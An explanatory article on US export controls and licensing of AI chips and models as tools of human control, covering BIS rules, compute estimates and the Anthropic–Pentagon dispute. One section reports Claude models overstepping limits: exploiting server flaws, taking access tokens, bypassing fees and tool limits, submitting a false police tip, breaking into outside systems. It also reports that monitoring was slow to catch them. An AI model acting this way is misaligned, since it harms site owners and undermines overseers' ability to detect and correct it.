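# Export controls and licensing of powerful AI models as means of human control

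## Background: models, computing power and export licenses

Export controls are laws that require a person to get a government's permission, called an export license, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 those items have included the advanced chips that companies use to train AI. In January 2025 BIS extended the controls to some AI models, but it never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. In June 2026 BIS ordered the company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two of its models. Some proposals go further and would require a license to train or release a powerful model even if nothing crosses a border. Some supporters of these measures defend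 them as a way to keep powerful AI under human control.

### Training, weights and access

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it in code. Until the model has processed a great deal of real data, "its outputs will be largely meaningless", according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that briefly put models on the control list. The developers then train the model by feeding data through it while an algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that set how much each operation counts. A language model's data is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of its training, the model predicts the next token, and the algorithm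 shifts the weights slightly toward values that would have made the prediction better. After trillions of tokens, the weights have values that no person chose one by one, and they contain nearly everything the model has learned.

The weights are a computer file, large but easy to copy. BIS explained that they are valuable because architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, which can be much easier than training new weights. Anyone who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it. For that reason, BIS created control-list entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, which it has since deleted.

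If a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and run it on their own computers without needing anything more from the developer. They can copy the model, train it further on their own data, and remove any refusals the developer built in. The developer can't take it back. With a closed-weight model, the user sends a prompt over the internet to servers belonging to the developer or a host, where the model runs, and receives only the answer. The company can log, filter or refuse the prompt, or close the user's account.

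BIS has treated downloading software differently from using it remotely. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency has long counted making software available for download abroad as an export. It historically did not count foreigners' use of software on a US server as an export, provided they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Both the June 2026 order and the November 2026 rule narrowed that position on remote use.

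### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. A simple formula gives a good first estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token the model processes, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six. Only active parameters are counted because many recent models divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. The unused groups make the file larger but add very little computation.

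Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, all active, on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a seventeenth of the compute, despite 50% more training text. The second model might well have a trillion parameters in total, which would make the two model files about the same size. A rule with a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would cover the first model but not the second.

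If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real use, finishing the first run in five weeks would take about 100,000 chips, and finishing the second would take about 6,000. Governments that want to slow a rival's AI development focus on chips because the largest runs need them in quantities that are hard to hide and hard to buy in small batches. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, so a few servers can run a model that only a large data center could have trained. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so training the second model used as much arithmetic as writing 90 trillion tokens of output would.

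The formula leaves out the computing power used for failed runs and experiments, for generating training data with other models, and for much of the later training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. It also depends on two numbers that many developers no longer publish, so outsiders have to guess them.

### The US export control system

Congress set the aims of the export control system in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under the act, controls should be "tailored to focus on those core technologies" that could pose a serious threat to national security. The government must also keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership, which the act treats as a security interest too. BIS's two goals can therefore conflict, since a control that keeps chips from a rival also prevents an American company from selling them.

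BIS writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They apply to most goods, software and technology leaving the United States, and to American items sent on from one foreign country to another. They also cover some foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content or were made using American technology. Publicly available software and technology mostly fall outside the regulations, with exceptions such as some encryption software.

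The EAR are built around the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. Anything within the EAR that has no entry goes into a catch-all class, EAR99. The license requirements take the form of ten general prohibitions, which BIS summarizes in *Part 732*, the official guide to using the regulations. The first three depend on what the item is and where it is going. The other seven apply, with few qualifications, to everything within the EAR, including ordinary goods such as office furniture. They forbid, among other things, dealing with a person whom BIS has barred from exporting, supplying a prohibited end use, and going ahead with a sale while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS can also tell a single company, in what lawyers call an is-informed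 letter, that certain transfers now need a license.

Exporters don't always have to apply for a license when the regulations require one. License exceptions are standing permissions that an exporter may use without applying, as long as it meets their terms. They mostly lift the first three prohibitions and rarely the others.

When an exporter has to apply for a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of transfer. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from the first policy to the second for sales to China and Macau. To qualify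 for case-by-case review, the exporter had to certify, among other things, that the US market had enough of the chip, that making it for China would not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the recipient had shown adequate security. Every such sale still needed a license, which BIS could refuse.

### One shipment of servers

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell 500 AI servers for $150 million to a Malaysian company that runs a data center near Kuala Lumpur. The steps in BIS's guide are numbered up to 29, although an exporter shipping from the United States can skip several.

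The manufacturer first classifies the servers, either by itself or by asking BIS, which must answer. An honest mistake in classification doesn't remove the need for a license. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers built around them as 4A090.

The exporter next checks the destination. For most entries, the exporter looks up the reason for control on the Country Chart, where an X beside a country means a license is required. For AI chips and servers, the regulations name the countries directly. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries on November 19, 2026. BIS cited the risk of diversion, meaning that goods end up with someone other than the stated buyer. The manufacturer in the example therefore needs a license. If the buyer or its ultimate parent company were headquartered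 in the United States, the manufacturer could ship the same servers to the same city without a license, provided it filed the required reports.

Then the manufacturer checks the recipient. It searches the government's lists for the buyer, any intermediary, and the final user of the machines. It also has to find out who owns each of these parties. BIS (2026) confirmed in May guidance that the license requirement for advanced chips applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China), wherever the company itself is located. A seller therefore needs a license to supply these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia or Norway.

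The end use can also create a license requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license for advanced chips bound for a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide companies from those same countries with more than a set amount of computing power. BIS counts the amount in total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Under the guide's general advice, an exporter may rely on what a customer tells it unless it sees a red flag, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, a buyer who declines installation included in the price, or a request for 120-volt equipment in a 220-volt country. Once it sees one, it must inquire, and it may not tell its sales staff to avoid hearing the answer. The November rule is stricter for chips because BIS expects exporters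 and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership even without a red flag.

If no license exception fits, the manufacturer applies for a license, with documents to support what it says about the buyer and the use. Concealing or misstating a material fact is an offense. If BIS approves the sale, the manufacturer violates the rules if it breaks any condition in the license. Before shipping, it files an electronic export record with the license number, the ECCN and a description identical to the one on the license, and it puts a destination statement on the invoice. It keeps its records for five years. If the buyer later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a license, even though the servers have not moved.

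By this point, BIS officials have learned about a machine, a place, a company and a stated purpose. Nobody has examined an AI model, and the officials have no occasion to ask how any model that will run on the servers behaves.

### Penalties

According to BIS's *Penalties*, each criminal violation of the EAR carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without a criminal conviction, BIS can still impose administrative penalties of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation every January, but the White House budget office suspended the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without price data for October 2025 (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The $374,474 figure was still in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *§ 6.3 Adjustments for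 inflation to civil monetary penalties*).

The fixed sum hardly matters for AI hardware, because it sets the maximum penalty only for transactions worth less than about $187,000. For the 500 servers, the maximum would be $300 million. BIS has imposed the maximum at least once. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes a civil penalty of $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the sales, against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. Its equipment had reached China from South Korea without the necessary licenses. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* quotes an enforcement official named Peters on the settlement. Peters argued that even the maximum fines under ECRA are too low.

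BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which a manufacturer that sells worldwide might fear more than the fine. A denial order bars the company from taking part in any transaction covered by the EAR, and other businesses break the law if they join it in one. If officials think a violation is under way or imminent, they can issue a temporary order lasting up to 180 days without first hearing the company's side.

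### What a license is, and what an export license covers

If an activity needs a license, it is illegal until an official approves it, so a developer that gets no answer may not proceed. Other kinds of regulation leave the decision with the developer. Under a registration rule, it tells the government who it is and what it makes, but needs no approval to continue. Under a notification rule, it reports a particular event, such as the start of a large training run, and may then proceed, sometimes after a waiting period in which officials can object. A testing duty requires it to run certain tests and perhaps hand over the results, but it still decides whether to release the model. (If the law forbids release until the model passes, the testing duty has become a license requirement.) Liability rules require nothing in advance, but the developer must pay if its model does harm, and lawmakers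 hope that this prospect will make it careful.

Under the November rule, the same 500 servers need a license if the Malaysian buyer is locally owned but only a report if its parent is American. Governments often combine these tools, and people sometimes say "licensing" when they mean a milder one.

An export license is narrower still, because it permits a transfer. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export first as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes export control law as built around "discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another", and finds that it fits awkwardly with a model that answers prompts around the clock. A few provisions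 reach beyond transfers. For example, Americans may not support certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence programs, even when they export nothing.

These controls do not cover training within the United States. A company that buys its chips in the United States, trains a model in Texas and keeps the weights there needs no export license for the training run, regardless of how much compute it uses or what the model can do. If the company employs foreign engineers, it may need a license before showing them controlled technology. BIS would then decide only whether those engineers may see the technology, and the training could go ahead without them.

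## What human control means, and the argument for licensing

Officials at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who license a shipment of AI servers decide who may have the machines. But people who talk about keeping AI under human control often mean that somebody can tell an AI system what to do, correct it when it goes wrong and switch it off. A government can have a lot of one kind of control and very little of the other.

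### Two kinds of control

Control over an AI system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop it. It depends on how the model behaves and on whether anyone is watching closely enough to step in. Control over the system's holders is a government's ability to decide who may have or use it, which depends on laws, borders, security and the supply of chips. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A company could keep a model in a guarded data center, open only to vetted staff, and still find that it does not follow their instructions, while an open-weight model might follow every instruction even though no government can decide who downloads it.

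The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write to inform governments, describes loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. These scenarios could come about if systems gained abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. A model that faithfully obeys a criminal is still under someone's control. The experts therefore class loss of control as a malfunction and deliberate harm as misuse, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* relates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses a definition that covers a somewhat different range of outcomes.

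The Safety Report supports the concern behind licensing but does not recommend licensing. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

### Thieves with an obedient model

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a closed model, run them on rented servers and train away its refusals. The model then does what they ask and stops when they tell it to, and they can retrain it if they dislike its behavior. The thieves have full control over the system, while the developer has none. A government that would never have licensed them can do little short of finding and seizing the computers.

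Testing the model for obedience would not have helped, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to whoever steals it.

Developers already plan for theft separately from other misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it announced one set of measures to make the weights harder to steal and another to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Claude 4 You*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the announcement. The measures against weapons misuse work best while the model runs on servers that Anthropic or an approved host controls, so they protect little once someone steals the weights. Export law is well suited to theft because all of the danger comes from who has the weights.

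### An authorized developer whose model goes too far

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken actions that nobody at the company intended on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behavior into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to escape the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

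The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which the company had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. On the night of July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

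The tip is fairly weak evidence of a model slipping out of control. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out using forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. A person with the same instructions would have known better, but the wording of the instructions was partly to blame.

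The other cases are harder to attribute to drafting. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used the script to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and sent requests directly to the server behind the map. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model queried a state agency's database "without paying the fee". Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given.

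None of it amounts to loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. Anthropic could still stop its models, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It described the real-world impact as minimal. But a developer can't stop an action it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic found the police tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), while Anthropic says it was October 8. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable.

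Slow detection had been a problem before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, covers four more serious cases in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems. The test operators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed a batch of records containing the fourth. That case dated from January, and the company didn't identify the records until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and the search found nothing else as severe. With that many transcripts, people's ability to correct one model depends partly on how well another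 model reads the records.

Controlling who holds a model would not have helped in the case disclosed in October, because Anthropic was an authorized American developer running its own models. An order about who may use a model, like the one BIS issued in June, doesn't change what the model does for authorized users. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, responded to the disclosure by calling for independent verification of AI systems, which an outside body can do whether or not it has the power to refuse permission.

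### A developer and a government that disagree

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two later fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused any restrictions. Yet Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The public dispute was therefore more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the military planned them.

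On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within days the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic argued was contradictory.

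The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. Lin called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

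On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the defense secretary's job.

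Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the panel for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its reasoning when Congress's words point to different threats. The petition was pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The court had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

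The dispute was about whose instructions should take priority when a developer's conflict with a customer's, not about any claim that Claude had disobeyed anyone. If a developer trains a model to refuse to pick targets and the model refuses, the developer sees control working as intended, while a commander sees equipment that fails in the field.

Whether humans control an autonomous weapon depends on the decision in question. A commander may decide when to launch the weapon and be able to recall it, while no person decides whom it kills.

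The term "human control" does not specify which humans have control. They might be the developer's staff, the person typing, a military commander, elected officials or the public. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions in war belong to officials accountable to the president and the American people, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This argument is strong for battlefield decisions, since nobody elected Anthropic, but weaker for domestic surveillance, because officials who can secretly watch the public have less reason to fear its judgment.

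### The argument for licensing

Supporters of licensing want someone to check a powerful system before it can do harm, because a developer that loses control of it may cause harm that no fine or lawsuit can undo. They also doubt that every developer will hold back voluntarily while its rivals press on. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, comes close to this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A license would require developers to hold back such a model.

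For licensing to keep powerful AI under human control, four premises have to hold:

1. Officials can pick out beforehand the systems that could escape control.
2. An authority can judge whether those systems will stay correctable.
3. The authority's refusals and conditions hold, so that nobody obtains the same capability elsewhere.
4. The authority uses its power for this purpose and answers for how it uses it.

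What "beforehand" means depends on the license. Officials deciding on a training license have only plans and an estimate of training compute, because the model doesn't exist yet. Officials deciding on a deployment license can examine the finished model, but the developer is already running it by then. Anthropic's October incidents all happened in its own evaluations and internal use, which a license to release a model to the public would not necessarily cover. A rule that covered only the most capable models could also have missed Haiku 4.5.

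Judging whether a model will stay correctable means predicting what it will do in situations no one has tested. A record of good answers is some evidence, but the authority needs to know whether the model will still accept correction when a restriction prevents it from finishing a task.

The argument for licensing assumes that refusals hold, which again requires control over who has the capability. If an authority refuses a license to one developer, but a less careful developer builds the same system abroad or thieves copy it, the refusal has changed who holds the capability and may have made it less safe. Chip controls, security rules for model weights and limits on remote access can help refusals hold, but they help much less with identifying dangerous systems or judging them.

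The importance of the fourth premise, accountability, depends on which humans are supposed to have control. If control by any humans counts, a corrupt authority that keeps every model obedient to itself has kept AI under human control, and the argument does not need the premise. Few supporters of licensing would accept that. If human control means control by people who answer to the public, the premise is essential, and the Pentagon dispute shows how it could fail even without corruption. An executive branch that treats a developer's restrictions as a security risk could use a licensing power to demand fewer of them. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants that power to come with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

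### When a premise holds only in part

The argument needs its premises about identification, judgment and enforcement to all hold, because licensing stops a dangerous system only if all three steps succeed. Suppose the rules pick out 80% of the systems that would escape control, officials correctly refuse 80% of those, and 80% of the refusals hold. Licensing then stops 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the dangerous systems. If any of the three rates is zero, licensing stops none of them.

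Whether 51% is good depends on how much damage one escaped system can do. If people could contain and repair the harm, halving the number of escapes would be well worth it. If the harm from a single escape could be irreversible, the relevant figure is the chance that no system escapes. If there are ten dangerous systems and the failures are independent, that chance is 0.512^10, or about one in 800. Raising each of the three figures to 95% increases the chance to only about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people can agree that licensing would work fairly well and still disagree about whether it would keep AI under control.

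An authority that cannot predict a model's behavior may still be able to impose useful conditions. It could require the developer to keep logs, report incidents within days, give outside evaluators access and stop a model on request. The authority would then rely less on foresight and more on noticing problems and responding to them. The July police tip shows the risk of relying on the developer to notice problems. A 60-day review that began on the day of the tip would have ended twelve days before Anthropic knew about it.

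Accountability doesn't fit the multiplication, because a licensing authority can itself do harm. If it pursues ends other than protecting the public, it may approve dangerous systems from favored companies and refuse safe ones from critics. An authority that is only partly accountable could therefore leave the public worse off than no licensing at all, whereas a threshold that misses some dangerous systems mostly leaves the public less protected than it hoped.

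Enforcement could also work only for a time. Suppose refusing a license keeps everyone from having a capability for a year, until a rival or a thief obtains it. The year is valuable if researchers can use it to make such systems reliably correctable, or if others can use it to prepare defenses. Licensing has succeeded if that work takes eight months, but if it takes five years, the refusal has only delayed the danger by a year, which has some value but is not control. If the delay binds only the developers who apply for licenses, it also shrinks their lead, and a less careful developer may build the capability first.

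Amodei's position is roughly an argument for buying time. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wants developers to slow down enough to steer it safely. Under the same plan, the United States would seek cooperation with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". If export controls slowed China's developers, they could give American companies room to slow down too. The companies would then have to use that time to make their models easier to correct, because export controls would not do this themselves.

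## Chips and rented computing power

Export controls can delay a rival developer only if they restrict something it needs and cannot copy. Chips fit that description better than anything else in AI. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it began to restrict their rental too.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Someone who steals a model's weights can make a thousand copies at almost no cost, but stolen chips can't be copied. Chips also need a building with a large power supply, they cross borders with customs paperwork, and an inspector can count them. A manufacturer will notice an order for 50,000 chips, whereas a developer may not notice that someone has taken a file from its servers.

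Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those used outside China, and AMD is its main competitor. Both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States can therefore restrict much of the world's supply by regulating a handful of firms, and a country that wants to do without those firms has to recreate several industries.

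Some of those firms are foreign, though, so Washington depends on other governments and on factories that may not know what they are making, since a designer could pass off an AI chip as something harmless. BIS addressed this problem in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory that handles advanced chips for a designer BIS has not approved or authorized must presume that they are restricted data center chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule left factories fewer ways to rebut this presumption. Some senators want to go further and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

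Export controls also restrict only future deliveries, so chips delivered under a lenient policy keep working for years after the policy is tightened.

### The controls since 2022

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, mainly targeting China. That rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those versions too by relying on computing power instead. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended BIS's control over foreign-made products. The January 2025 framework that put model weights on the control list would also have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in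 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Policy has since loosened toward China and tightened toward third countries. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

The United States still bars sales of its most advanced chips to China. Sellers of the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, must meet the conditions described earlier on American supply and the buyer's security. They must also have the chips tested independently in the United States to verify their performance, according to the Federal Register (2026).

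BIS normally keeps its licensing decisions confidential. On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under ECRA to publish some of them (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). From December 2025 through May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

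Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the licenses. BIS's tables mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes, although McGuire described the chips as "shipped" to these companies. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them to China, so deliveries seem to have totaled tens of thousands of chips, a small fraction of what BIS approved.

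### The November 2026 rule

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them in Malaysia. BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping the hardware. (US agencies have called AI "super intelligence" since September.) Oddly, the release also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

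The main new provision, § 744.24 of the regulations, requires a license for chips bound for data centers that will provide "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Country Group D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption against renting to a Chinese company.

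The license requirement depends on what the sender knows at the time of the transaction. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, meaning centers networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator that rents 500 Nvidia H100 chips to Chinese companies from each of two data centers is over the threshold if the centers are linked. If they aren't, each center is well under it. The law firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS could add their TPP together.

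When a later change of use requires a license, whoever owns or operates the data center, or otherwise makes the transfer, must get it, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made machine, because § 744.24 does not exempt products with only a small share of American content.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is BIS's most practical threat against a foreign company, which may have no assets in the United States but will want more chips. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements. The legal status of older rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster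 considers some of the rule's assertions about them "contestable", which matters to operators who believed they were acting lawfully.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or a social media app shows its users, are exempt because, according to BIS, they do not pose the same threat to national security. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that companies using the exemption must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions. The exemption is sensible but hard to enforce, because a chip used to rank videos could also train a language model. Inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing as well as count them.

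The rule's separate license requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries applies to any quantity of advanced chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The exemption for American-owned companies covers only this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that wants to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers is still subject to § 744.24.

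The rule applies to exports and to transfers between or within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that never leave the United States. A group of senators had asked Commerce on November 12 to address gaps involving the US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Trump has described a much stricter policy than the one his government published. At a briefing on November 20 he said "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", but added that he had not yet briefed his own officials. The published rule allows such data centers, though it requires a license in some cases.

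### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, which it processes about twice as fast. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. If the 500 servers in the earlier Malaysian example held eight H100s each, the data center would have 4,000 chips and could rent nearly a fifth of them to Chinese companies without a license under § 744.24.

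A set of chips at the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic has a peak speed of 12,000,000 / 16, or 750,000 trillion operations a second. Training runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40% of peak, which is a reasonable assumption, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years. The table compares this with two quantities from the China sales. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed.

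| Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s, the rental threshold | 13 months | 10.5 years |
| 10,000 H200s, the reported delivery to each of several Chinese companies | 29 days | 10 months |
| 75,000 H200s, the number BIS approved for Alibaba | 4 days | 39 days |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would cut these times by up to half. Even then, nobody would spend five years on a model that competitors would overtake within months. The threshold therefore prevents a company that rents up to the limit at one data center from doing the largest training runs. The company could get 15,000 chips by renting the same amount at each of 20 unlinked data centers, but the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and slow connections between the sites would leave them idle much of the time.

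Smaller runs would still be possible. The second model in the earlier example, with 40 billion active parameters, took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A Chinese company could train it within the threshold in about nine months. Further training of a finished model takes much less computing power. Training that model on another 10 billion tokens, perhaps written by a stronger model, would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or a little over two hours.

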